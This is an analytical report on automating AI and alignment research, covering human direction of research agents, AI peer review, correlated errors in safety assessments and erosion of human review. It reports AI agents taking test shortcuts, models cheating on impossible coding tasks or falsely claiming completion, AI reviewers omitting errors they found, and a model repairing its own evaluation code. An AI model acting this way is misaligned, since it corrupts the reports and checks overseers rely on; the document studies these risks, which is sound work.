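*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, October 2026) measured how much human direction improves a research agent's work. The researchers, led from Meta's FAIR lab, asked an agent running on Muse Spark 1.1 to create benchmarks for other research agents. The agent had to decide what to measure, find source material, write ten tasks and a scoring method, and then revise everything over ten rounds. After each round, AI models attempted the tasks, and an AI judge checked whether the tasks were sound and useful. The agent aimed to make a valid benchmark on which the models scored as low as possible.

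Li and colleagues gave the agent either no direction, one sentence about what to measure, or a detailed specification with a chosen set of sources. The table shows the scores for two of the benchmarks. Rebuttal Bench tests judgments of whether an author's reply resolves a reviewer's objection, and Graveyard Bench tests whether an agent can propose ideas that earlier research has not ruled out. Claude Opus 5 took no part in the revisions, so its low scores suggest that the tasks are also hard for models they were not developed against.

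| Direction from a person | Muse Spark 1.1 on Rebuttal Bench | Claude Opus 5 on Rebuttal Bench | Claude Opus 5 on Graveyard Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the agent chose its own benchmark) | 90 | 98 | 98 |
| One sentence | 84.4 | 83.1 | 90.7 |
| Detailed specification and sources | 43.5 | 65.9 | 84.4 |

Li and colleagues conclude that people still matter most in the ideation phase, when someone decides what to build and how. By this report's categories, though, much of what people contributed was experiment design and literature work. The single sentence already specified which problem to work on, and it lowered Muse Spark's score on Rebuttal Bench by less than 6 points. Adding the detailed specification and the sources lowered it by another 41 points. The agent received the specification and sources together, so the study can't show which helped more.

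The figures in the first row come from a single run, in which the agent also worked on a different topic, so the benefit of the one sentence is uncertain. A benchmark can also be hard without being worth solving. An AI judge checked for usefulness, but it ran on the same model as the agent. Li and colleagues describe deciding which problems are meaningful as "a judgment we do not yet know how to delegate".

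People could also help after the work had begun. On a third benchmark, about bugs that silently make training worse, the agent had nearly stopped making progress after five rounds. Li and colleagues then continued the run in two copies. In one, a person told the agent to use jobs lasting several hours, complete files instead of excerpts, and tests of how the repaired code behaved. Muse Spark's score on the best version of the benchmark fell to 64.2, compared with 88.1 in the copy that continued alone. The instructions were all about how to measure, not what to measure. In Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures, by contrast, starting from a human idea hardly helped, perhaps because people had already chosen the measures.

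Someone who directs agents in this way also chooses the next problem partly from the results they report, so an unnoticed shortcut could lead her to choose the wrong one. The second part of the study, HackBench, tests whether AI monitors can find such shortcuts. It contains 169 records of agents working on machine-learning tasks, each with at least one shortcut. Agents took the shortcuts themselves in 41 records, and Li and colleagues had an AI model insert them into the other 128. A typical record has 264 commands, only one of which is part of a shortcut, and the monitor has to identify that command.

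Claude Opus 5 did best. On average, it found 73% of the offending commands in a record, and 70% of its flags were correct. Its F1 score, which balances the two rates, was 64.9 out of 100, compared with 61.5 for Muse Wonder and less than 53 for each of the other six models. A monitor can notice that something is wrong without finding the exact command, so these scores may understate how useful it would be as an alarm. But every record contains a shortcut, so the test can't measure how often a monitor would raise a false alarm about honest work.

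### Research programmes

In a May 2026 risk report that Kanke cites, METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. This doesn't show how well AI would choose research problems. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient to measure progress in automating AI research more generally.

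A good test of the ability to choose research problems would be very hard to build. A programme can take years to produce results, and by then the model that chose it will be obsolete. Nobody sees what would have happened if the same people had spent those years on something else. Being chosen can also make a programme look like the right choice, because a programme that receives more money and better researchers will probably produce more. In alignment, the value of a programme may also depend on AI systems that nobody has built yet.

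Researchers would also need many programmes to measure a difference in success rates. Suppose 20% of the programmes chosen by people succeed, and 30% of those chosen by AI. Researchers would need to follow about 300 programmes of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level. A research organisation might start only a few programmes in a decade.

Testing models on past choices would be faster, but a current model's training data already includes how those programmes turned out. Researchers could train a model only on older text, but it would be a different and probably weaker model. They would also have to decide which programmes had succeeded. Trehan and Chopra point to earlier research showing that citation counts, an obvious measure, reflect an author's visibility and connections more than the quality of the work.

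### Two readings of research taste

Anthropic thinks AI may learn research taste, as it learned to explain why a joke is funny. Its best evidence is that models have become better at choosing next steps. But the tests may measure only the part of taste that people agree on, and miss the ability to recognise a good problem when most colleagues don't. If so, a model could score perfectly and still be unable to choose a research programme well.

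The first reading has fairly good support for small decisions. Researchers soon find out whether a next step worked, so developers can use the results to train a model as well as to test it. The evidence that AI is improving at larger decisions is much weaker. In *TASTE*, Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and the older, smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *IdeaTaste*, models trained before 2026 matched more of the human ideas than later models did.

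The second reading fits how these larger tests work. *TASTE* scores models on agreement with confident researchers, and *IdeaTaste* scores them on agreement with what a field went on to publish, so neither can give a model credit for correctly rejecting the majority's choice. This limit of the tests doesn't show that AI can't learn the rest of taste. Both readings could be partly true. AI might first learn the judgements that experience confirms quickly or that most experts share.

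To tell the readings apart, researchers could take pairs of proposals on which a model and experienced researchers disagree, carry out both, and have people judge the results without knowing who preferred which. If the model's choices did at least as well, the model would have learned more than how to predict the researchers' opinions. Kanke did something similar with small experiments, running even those the models ranked last, but used AI judges and no human rankings. Projects like those in *TASTE*, with a computing budget of $15,000 a month for four months, would cost up to $60,000 each, so fifty disputed pairs would cost up to $6 million, not including researchers' pay. Agents might do the work for less, but people would still have to judge 100 finished projects.

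## Judging finished research and the overall case for safety

Final evaluation involves two judgements. One is whether a finished piece of research is sound, for example whether fine-tuning really made a model less likely to give in to its users. The other is whether all the evidence about a system shows that it is safe enough to use. Sound research doesn't guarantee a sound verdict on the system, because researchers can write fifty careful papers and miss the same danger in all of them. Conferences have already tried using AI for the first judgement on tens of thousands of papers, but the case for and against using it for the second still rests mostly on argument.

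### How a language model reviews a paper

The simplest way to get an AI review is to give a model the paper and ask for a referee's report. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe a longer procedure, which the AAAI conference on AI used for its 2026 meeting:

1. Software converts the PDF into text, and the model receives both versions.
2. The model examines the paper in five passes, which cover how it frames the problem, its presentation, its experiments, its correctness and its significance. Each pass builds on the earlier ones.
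3. When it checks the experiments and the mathematics, the model can run Python code. When it judges significance, it can search the web for related papers.
4. It combines its findings in a draft review, checks the draft for unsupported claims and misreadings, and revises it.
5. An automated check looks for problems such as missing sections or clues to the authors' identities, and a person inspects the serious ones.

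The system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than a day, at under a dollar each. It did not score papers or recommend a decision, and every paper also had at least two human reviews.

### Trials at three conferences

In an earlier trial at the 2025 machine-learning conference ICLR, AI commented on human reviews instead of writing its own. Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, used a chain of five language models to look for vague criticism, questions already answered in the submission, and rude remarks. When one reviewer asked how a method performed on the model Llama, the system pointed to a table of results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

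*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two rules at another large conference, ICML 2026. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own writing, but not to assess the paper.

| Conference | What the organisers compared | Effect on the reviews | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 | A random half of reviews, selected for AI feedback, with the rest | 26.6% of reviewers who got feedback revised their review; 9.4% of the control group did | 32.3% of papers accepted with feedback and 30.8% without, a difference that could be chance |
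| AAAI-26 | One AI review of every paper with the human reviews | Survey respondents rated the AI reviews higher on six of nine criteria | 13.8% of committee respondents said the AI review changed their view of the paper |
| ICML 2026 | The two rules, assigned at random to some of the papers and reviewers | Reviews about 5.5% to 7% longer where the rule allowed AI | 27.0% and 26.5% of papers accepted under the two rules |

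AI feedback seems to have improved the reviews at ICLR. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89% of 100 pairs. These pairs came from reviewers who had followed more than 60% of the advice, so the result reflects the feedback's effect when reviewers used it, not its average effect.

The small effect on decisions is harder to interpret, because none of the trials let AI decide anything. AAAI also had no comparison group of papers without an AI review. In an anonymous survey after the ICML trial, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban said they had used a language model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser rule admitted at least one forbidden use. The ICML trial therefore shows that the choice of rule hardly affected decisions, but not what would happen if AI judged the papers.

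In the AAAI survey, respondents rated AI reviews against human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for finding technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points the respondents hadn't considered. Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors of their own. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI was bad at judging a paper's novelty and importance. These figures cover only people who chose to respond, and authors were more favourable to the AI than committee members were.

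### How much human reviewers disagree

Human reviewers are not a very reliable standard for AI to match. NeurIPS twice had two committees judge the same papers independently. *The Review Lottery* (2026) reports that they disagreed on 25.9% of the papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, a 23% disagreement rate means that each rejects 46% of the papers the other accepts. Two committees that picked a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5%, so human review is only moderately more consistent than random selection.

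*Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that its AI reviewer predicted acceptance about as accurately as the human reviewers in the 2021 experiment predicted one another's decisions. The human reviewers scored 66% on balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on accepted and rejected papers, so guessing scores 50%.

*When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) cites an early study in which GPT-4's comments on papers also overlapped with those of human reviewers, about as much as human reviewers' comments overlapped with one another. The overlap was 30.9% of GPT-4's points for papers in *Nature* journals and 39.2% for ICLR papers. Papers with known errors are a better test, because agreement can't show which reviewer is right when they differ.

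### Papers with planted errors

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors concerned citations, numbers, mathematics or general consistency, and ranged from subtle ones, which might change the second decimal place of a number in the abstract, to blatant ones, which might make a set of percentages add up to more than 100%.

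The results depended heavily on the model. Given a one-sentence request for a referee's report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. Detailed instructions helped the two weaker models a great deal. When Claude ran as an agent with access to code and papers, it only read the paper and replied if given the short request, but with the detailed instructions it wrote and ran 21 programs to check the numbers and mathematics.

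Claude could download the papers that the astrophysicists cited but never did, and it found only 26.7% of the citation errors. Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, has to read the cited papers, and it found 46.7%. Skepthical's advantage disappeared in machine learning, probably because the models already knew much of the literature.

Other tests found lower rates. *ProReviewer* (2026) used 115 papers, each with one error that undermined a finding, result or conclusion. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open models on submissions to ICLR 2026. Biswas and colleagues planted errors in published papers to test the AAAI system.

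| Test | Planted errors | Share that AI reviewers found |
|---|---|---|
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 357 | Best system: 71% in astrophysics, 81% in machine learning |
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 | 64% with the full procedure, 43% with a single prompt |
| *ProReviewer* | 115 | 27% for the best system |
| Alharbi | 145 | 12%, or 22% with an instruction to verify claims |

The models in Alharbi's test also scored papers far too generously. Human reviewers gave clear rejections an average of 3.4 out of 10 and clear acceptances 6.8, while the models gave both groups between 7 and about 8. When the models received only the text, half of their reviews described figures they had not been given.

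Human reviewers may do worse than the best AI systems at this kind of search. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews found an inserted flaw. One experiment can't establish a general rate, and volunteer reviewers may not try to verify every claim. Still, AI looks like a useful extra check for contradictions and wrong numbers, if a group has measured how well its chosen model and instructions work.

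A person then has to sort real errors from false alarms. For most of the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, fewer than 10% of the flags on the original papers were clearly false. But flags of mathematical errors were much less reliable. For the leading commercial models, 30% of them were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

AI reviewers also leave errors they have found out of the final review. In the AAAI system, the pass on significance found 53% of the errors planted to test it, but the final review mentioned only 45% of the planted errors. The system in *ProReviewer* sometimes recorded an error in its notes but left it out of the report. A researcher who reads only the final review will miss these findings, so it may be worth keeping and searching the notes.

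These tests mostly cover errors that someone can locate in a paper. Zubeldia and colleagues left out novelty, significance, missing controls and whether the experiments were adequate, because the right answers are less clear. But Biswas and colleagues planted faults in the evaluation of a method, and the AAAI system found 75% of them. That is encouraging for a project like the one on sycophancy, whose main weakness was that it measured yielding but not updating. However, planted errors may be easier to catch because they can leave inconsistencies elsewhere in the text, which need not happen when researchers never thought of a second measure.

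A model's preferences in writing could also affect its judgement. Zubeldia and colleagues cite *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), and they chose judges from three companies for their own test, which makes it harder for one model's preferences to decide the result. If a laboratory used copies of one model to write and review its papers, the same preferences could affect every review.

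### Why sound papers may not add up to a safe system

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps people study the next. Each round ends with an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is not scheming, meaning that it is not covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Such a plan could fail because the research agents sabotage it, or because nobody finds a way to align the next model. Bowkis and colleagues set both possibilities aside and argue that the plan could still fail:

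1. Developers need an assessment that shows low risk and is right about its own uncertainty.
2. Producing one involves fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and which people systematically misjudge.
3. AI agents that learn these tasks from human feedback will make errors that human reviewers tend to miss.
4. Different pieces of evidence share some of their errors, so a developer who treats them as independent will be too confident.
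5. Developers can't safely correct such mistakes by releasing the system and seeing what happens.

If all five are true, a developer could release a dangerously misaligned system in the sincere belief that it was safe.

The second premise holds only if people are unreliable judges, and a lack of clear criteria does not imply that they are. For example, people easily recognise a picture of a bus, even though it is hard to write down what makes it one. They can judge less easily what an honesty test implies about a model's future behaviour, because researchers can't put the model in a position to do serious harm just to see whether it does. Researchers instead use proxies, such as conversations with a test model or measurements of its internals, and have to judge how much those proxies matter. Research on making AI more capable has this problem less often, because a benchmark usually measures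 something close to what the developer wants.

Scientists have made such judgements badly before. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and gave up the idea only after experiments and a new theory. They could correct the mistake because they could keep testing and revising their theories.

For the third premise, Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why AI's errors may be harder to spot than a person's. Training rewards research that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones that reviewers overlook. AI also makes mistakes that people wouldn't think to check for, as when an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Agents can produce more research than people have time to review, and later systems may rely on concepts that people can't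 follow.

Models already misreport difficult work. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished an impossible task in 29% of samples. They acknowledge that these errors are fairly easy to catch, but claim that errors will get harder to catch. That is plausible, and the agents' habit of keeping mistakes that raise their scores supports it, but nobody has measured it for safety assessments.

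### Five tests with one shared flaw

To illustrate the fourth premise, suppose a developer runs five safety tests, each with a 20% chance of wrongly passing an unsafe system. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five pass an unsafe system is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

Now suppose all five tests assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. There is a 10% chance that this is wrong, and if it is, an unsafe system passes every test. Each test can still have a 20% error rate overall, if it wrongly passes an unsafe system about 11% of the time when the assumption holds. The chance that all five are wrong is then:

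0.1 + 0.9 × 0.111⁵ ≈ 10%

That is about 300 times higher than before, although no single test has become less reliable. The next table shows how this affects the final verdict, assuming that one system in five is unsafe before testing and that a safe system always passes.

| Tests that the system passes | Chance that an unsafe system passes them all | Chance that a system which passed is unsafe |
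|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 4.8% |
| Five independent tests | 0.03% | 0.008% |
| Five tests with the shared flaw | 10% | 2.4% |
| Fifty tests with the shared flaw | 10% | 2.4% |
| Five with the shared flaw and one independent of them | 2% | 0.5% |

Going from five to fifty flawed tests that all depend on the same assumption barely reduces the remaining risk, while adding one test that doesn't depend on it cuts that risk by about four fifths. Running the extra 45 tests takes little effort with AI, so a developer could easily produce a much longer report without making the system much safer.

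Some correlations are obvious, such as those between two papers that use the same interpretability method. Others don't appear when researchers compare papers in pairs. Suppose three results are each wrong half the time, and the number of wrong results is always odd. Any two of them will look independent, but all three will be wrong 25% of the time, rather than the 12.5% expected if all three were independent.

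The correlation can also change when a new model arrives. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of gradient hacking, in which a model influences its own training to protect its aims. Many papers might reasonably rest on the assumption that current models can't do this, and all of those papers would fail together if the next model can.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured how strongly AI reviewers' errors are correlated, and their results are less alarming than the example. They compared which astrophysics errors six reviewing systems caught and found correlations between systems of 0.2 to 0.54, where 0 means no more overlap than chance. Skepthical missed 29% of the errors, and Claude Code, with detailed instructions, missed 39%. If their misses were independent, both systems would miss about 11% of the errors. With their actual correlation of 0.27, both would miss about 17%.

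A second AI reviewer therefore helps, though less than multiplying the reviewers' error rates would suggest. But these systems differed in their instructions, tools and often their models. Many copies of one agent working in one laboratory would probably share more of their errors. Finding a wrong number in a paper is also much easier than noticing an assumption that a whole field has made.

### Human researchers share errors too

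Human researchers have the same problem, since they read the same papers, learn the same methods and follow the same fashions. Bowkis and colleagues agree, and claim only that automation will make the problem worse. Whether it does depends on how people use AI. Errors will probably become more correlated if copies of one model replace a varied group of researchers, but they could become less correlated if AI adds reviewers that make different mistakes from the existing staff. The AAAI survey gives some support for the second possibility, since 46.6% of committee respondents said the AI had raised concerns that a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49.4% said it had overlooked points a person would probably have caught.

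People might also trust AI research less. A developer who suspects a shared flaw can allow for it, as in the table, and conclude that the risk is 2.4% rather than 0.008%. In that case the main problem with unreliable AI research is waste, because a thousand papers may justify only a small change of mind. But someone still has to estimate how likely the flaw is. If the developer puts it at 1% instead of 10%, the risk after five passes appears to be about 0.3%, roughly a tenth of the true figure. No experiment can show which estimate is right, so estimating it is another fuzzy task.

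The most important disagreement is about iteration, which lets researchers learn quickly by testing an idea, finding out what went wrong and trying again. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith is optimistic about empirical alignment research because of people's record with ordinary science. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, responds that some alignment tasks lack safe feedback, because the outcome researchers need to see is sometimes a disaster.

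How much iteration helps therefore depends on the failure. A developer can release a slightly sycophantic model, hear complaints and correct it. It can also test an auditing agent on models with planted faults, because it knows the right answers. Such tests can show that the agent works on the faults researchers thought to plant, but they can't directly show that it works on a model that hides its aims in a way nobody anticipated, which is what a safety assessment ultimately needs to judge. So I think both sides are partly right. Iteration should catch many mistakes in individual studies, but it protects much less well against a wrong conclusion about a system powerful enough to do lasting damage.

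### What could reduce the risk

Bowkis and colleagues discuss several ways to make the final step easier. One is to rely on fewer studies, since a few results have fewer hidden connections than a few hundred. But if an AI agent picks the studies, the assessment depends on that agent's judgement of which ones matter. They also suggest having an agent run a small number of new studies that summarise what a larger body of research has learned. Another agent would then try to predict the larger body's conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would show how much of that research the new studies had captured.

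Developers can also map these connections in a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that links claims to the assumptions behind them and attaches a probability to each. In the five-test example, the network would show all five tests depending on one assumption, and the calculation would give 10%. But it can only include assumptions that somebody has noticed.

Other remedies are meant to make the agents themselves better at fuzzy tasks. Developers could train an agent on a related task that people can check, and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might become good at designing new ones. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent may learn the wrong lesson, and nobody will have a reliable way to tell.

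Scalable oversight methods help people supervise work they couldn't judge unaided, often by breaking a hard question into easier ones. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides until their disagreement comes down to a point that a person can decide. Bowkis and colleagues expect that some of the smaller questions, such as how far results from a deliberately misaligned model apply to an ordinary one, will still need expert judgement. They also see no good way for existing methods to recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated.

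Researchers can test some of these ideas now by choosing tasks with known answers. They could ask non-experts to judge work that experts can check, and see which methods bring the non-experts' judgments closer to the experts'. Or one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team, with AI help, tries to find them. This would extend the planted-error tests from single papers to a body of evidence. Some of the hidden errors could be assumptions that several papers share.

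### Who puts the evidence together now

Bowkis and colleagues describe an early stage of automation in which AI agents run experiments, build test environments and monitor other models, while people set the goals and assemble the safety assessment. Later, agents would write more of the assessment, and people would act more like a funder reading the results of a grant.

Anthropic's published work from 2026 mostly fits the early stage. Its agents reduced known alignment failures and ran audits, but people chose the measures and interpreted the results. In the January sabotage test, for example, the auditing agent collected the evidence, but a person had to find the decisive conversations and identify the saboteurs. Human judgement can also enter an assessment quite informally, as in the staff survey that Bowkis and colleagues point to in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document Anthropic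 published about the model's abilities and risks. One reason for caution about such evidence is that METR objected to a survey about this model. Another is that colleagues who use the same tools and discuss the same results may share a mistaken impression, so ten similar answers can be much weaker evidence than ten independent ones.

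## How delegating the lower functions can move the higher ones

At companies such as Anthropic, people still choose the research problems and assemble the safety assessments. They could keep both jobs and still lose much of their control over the results, because whoever makes the final decision usually bases it on work that others prepared. If AI writes the code, summarises the literature and proposes the options, it may determine much of the result before a person chooses.

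### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied this problem inside companies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Top executives, for example, can reject a division's project, but they often approve it because the division knows much more about it.

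In the model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The boss succeeds with probability *E*, in which case she picks her own favourite. The subordinate succeeds with probability *e*. If only he succeeds, which has probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it without examining it. If neither succeeds, no project goes ahead. The table shows the results when *e* is 0.9.

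| | Boss well informed (*E* = 0.8) | Boss poorly informed (*E* = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| The boss picks her favourite | 80% | 20% |
| The boss accepts the subordinate's favourite | 18% | 72% |
| Nothing goes ahead | 2% | 8% |

She has the same formal authority in both columns, since she could overrule him every time. How much she loses from the change depends on how closely their goals agree. Suppose her favourite project is worth 100 to her, and his is worth 90 to her on average. The fall in *E* then lowers the expected value of the decision from about 96 to 85. If his favourite is worth only 50 to her, the value falls from 89 to 56.

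A boss has less time to investigate each proposal when she has many subordinates or the decision is urgent. She also has less reason to investigate when the subordinate is good at his job. In the model, her gain from investigating is proportional to 1 − α*e*, where *e* measures how good he is at his job and α is the value to her of his preferred option, as a share of the value of her own. If α is 0.9, raising *e* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts that gain from 0.55 to 0.19. A research lead whose agents improve may therefore sensibly check them less, and real authority can pass to the agents without anyone being careless.

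Two of the model's assumptions fit AI research poorly. In Aghion and Tirole's account, one benefit of losing control is that a subordinate who expects to be overruled less often works harder to find good projects. An AI agent presumably works equally hard either way, so the benefit has to come from the time the boss saves. The basic model also assumes that the subordinate's favourite project never harms the boss, but accepting a wrong conclusion about a dangerous system could be far worse than doing nothing. In that case, an uninformed boss can still use her authority by refusing to approve any project until the subordinate shows that it isn't harmful, though this works only if she can verify what he shows her.

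### Four routes

The boss in the model can find things out for herself, but a researcher who has delegated the lower functions learns about her project largely through the agent's code and summaries. She may feel well informed while choosing among options the agent has already selected. This can happen in at least four ways.

Writing code can involve deciding what a concept means. Suppose the sycophancy researcher compares two training methods and asks an agent to write the scoring program. After method A, the model tells a mistaken user outright that they are right in 10% of replies, and hedges with a phrase such as "you may have a point" in another 40%. After method B, the figures are 20% and 10%. If the program counts only outright agreement, A looks less sycophantic, at 10% versus 20%. If it also counts hedges, B looks less sycophantic, at 30% versus 50%. Both definitions are defensible,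 so the program contains no silent error either way. The researcher still decides which method to pursue, but the agent's definition determined which one looked better.

Summaries can likewise change what researchers take to be known. An agent might read thirty papers and report that fine-tuning reliably reduces sycophancy, with "some trade-offs" in certain models. One of those trade-offs, which Ma and colleagues found, is that such training can make a model stubborn. Even if the search missed no papers, a researcher who reads only the summary may conclude that the problem is nearly solved and choose a different one to work on.

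An agent that gives a researcher a shortlist limits her options. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude's most common reason for stopping during coding sessions, at 35% of stops, was to offer the user a choice between approaches. This returns the decision to a person, which is better than choosing silently. But if there are twelve reasonable next experiments and the agent lists three at random, the researcher's favourite will be on the list only a quarter of the time. A good agent would choose better than at random, and she can always add her own experiment. She has to think of it first, though, and the models in Kanke's study mostly proposed experiments close to the papers they had read.

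The fourth route needs no proposal from an AI. Suppose a project with a clear score and a conceptual project each take eight weeks, and the conceptual one is worth twice as much, so a research group would choose it. If agents then cut the scored project to two weeks and do little to speed up the conceptual one, the group can finish four scored projects in eight weeks, which together are worth twice as much as the conceptual one. Switching looks sensible each time, and after a few years the group may work almost entirely on what it can measure, although nobody decided that it should. The switch may also be a mistake by the group's own standards, since a fourth fix for the same benchmark is probably worth less than the first.

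Anthropic's count shows that shortlists are common in coding, but it doesn't measure how often people would have preferred an option that wasn't on the list. The evidence for the other three routes consists of examples like these rather than measurements.

### What happens to review when output grows

There is more evidence about whether people still examine the work. Anthropic has said that human code review became a bottleneck as the company produced more code. This suggests that people were still reviewing, since otherwise no queue would have formed. But a queue also puts pressure on reviewers to read less carefully or to let something else do the reading.

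*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The measure of output was merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that have been accepted into shared code. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of new pull requests that the company attributed to AI rose from almost none to about 90%.

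| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share with at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

The number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5. For every 100 pull requests before, there were about 310 at the end. People commented on roughly 39 of the first 100 and 65 of the later 310, so the number with no human comment rose from about 61 to 245. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but the number she approved silently roughly doubled.

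These figures support the worry about real authority, at least over code, but they don't prove it, because a reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to add. He and colleagues also found that the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and they saw no sign of a sudden drop in quality. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this suggests that losing control did little harm. It doesn't show that people kept control, since a boss who accepts everything from an excellent subordinate also gets good results. A flat rate of reversals would be less reassuring for research code, where errors may go unnoticed and so never be reversed.

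The evidence from open-source projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or have notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor, so it may be due more to which contributors use AI than to how reviewers treat AI code. The review rate was lower still for the work of "fleet operators", the paper's term for what appear to be people who run many agents. It was about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, and later fell below 30%.

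Reviewers may look harder at the AI code they do review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of human review than human code. It also cites a finding that many AI-generated pull requests receive no review at all, which is compatible with the first result because unreviewed code doesn't produce a conversation. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), projects closed most AI-assisted pull requests without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, though one would normally want their code to get more scrutiny.

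### Approvals and interruptions

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy is the best evidence that people change how they supervise rather than stop supervising. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. New users turned on automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users let Claude work and step in when it matters.

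That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers are small. The Decoder interprets the same data as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. A typical session has about four turns, so a rate of 9% means roughly one interruption every three sessions. Users interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction in 32% of cases, because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and to change the requirements in only 5%. The last figure may be low because users set the requirements well at the start, but the data mostly show people supervising how Claude works, and are weak evidence of whether they reconsider what the work is for.

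People also supervise AI less closely on harder tasks. On Anthropic's programming interface, which other companies use to build agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps.

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use "complacency" to mean the tendency to stop checking a system that is usually right. It was common in a coding study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research firm hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

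Anthropic published this result to justify replacing human approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in people doing badly. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people protecting their own research data would probably be more careful. The decline during a session is harder to explain by low stakes, because the stakes were also low at the start.

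Ordinary usage data from the same source look better for human control. Users approve 97% of requests for single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they seem to save their attention for the decisions that matter more. That is encouraging for experiment design and problem selection, although users still have to notice what is wrong with a plan.

Someone who stops following the details may also lose track of the whole. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks for no clear reason, and added, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is a single remark from an internal discussion, but it describes the position of the poorly informed boss, who finds out how little she knows only when something goes wrong.

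### A model that worked on its own evaluation

In the most direct example from safety work, Anthropic staff used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure", as the company disclosed in the model's February 2026 system card. Anthropic recognised that a misaligned model could use such work to influence how its own capabilities are measured.

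Anthropic judged that this risk was not significant for Opus 4.6 because it thought its current training was unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is weaker if any of the evaluations behind it relied on infrastructure that the model had helped to repair. The disclosure doesn't specify which evaluations the model worked on, so it is unclear how many were affected.

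A model can influence its own evaluation without having hostile goals. When a scoring program fails on an unusual answer, someone has to decide whether to count the answer as wrong, skip it or run the test again. Each choice slightly changes what the test measures. If the model fixes the program and a hurried engineer accepts the fix, the model has helped define the capability being tested. Anthropic warned that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand". Aghion and Tirole's economic model also predicts this, since a boss with little time investigates only superficially.

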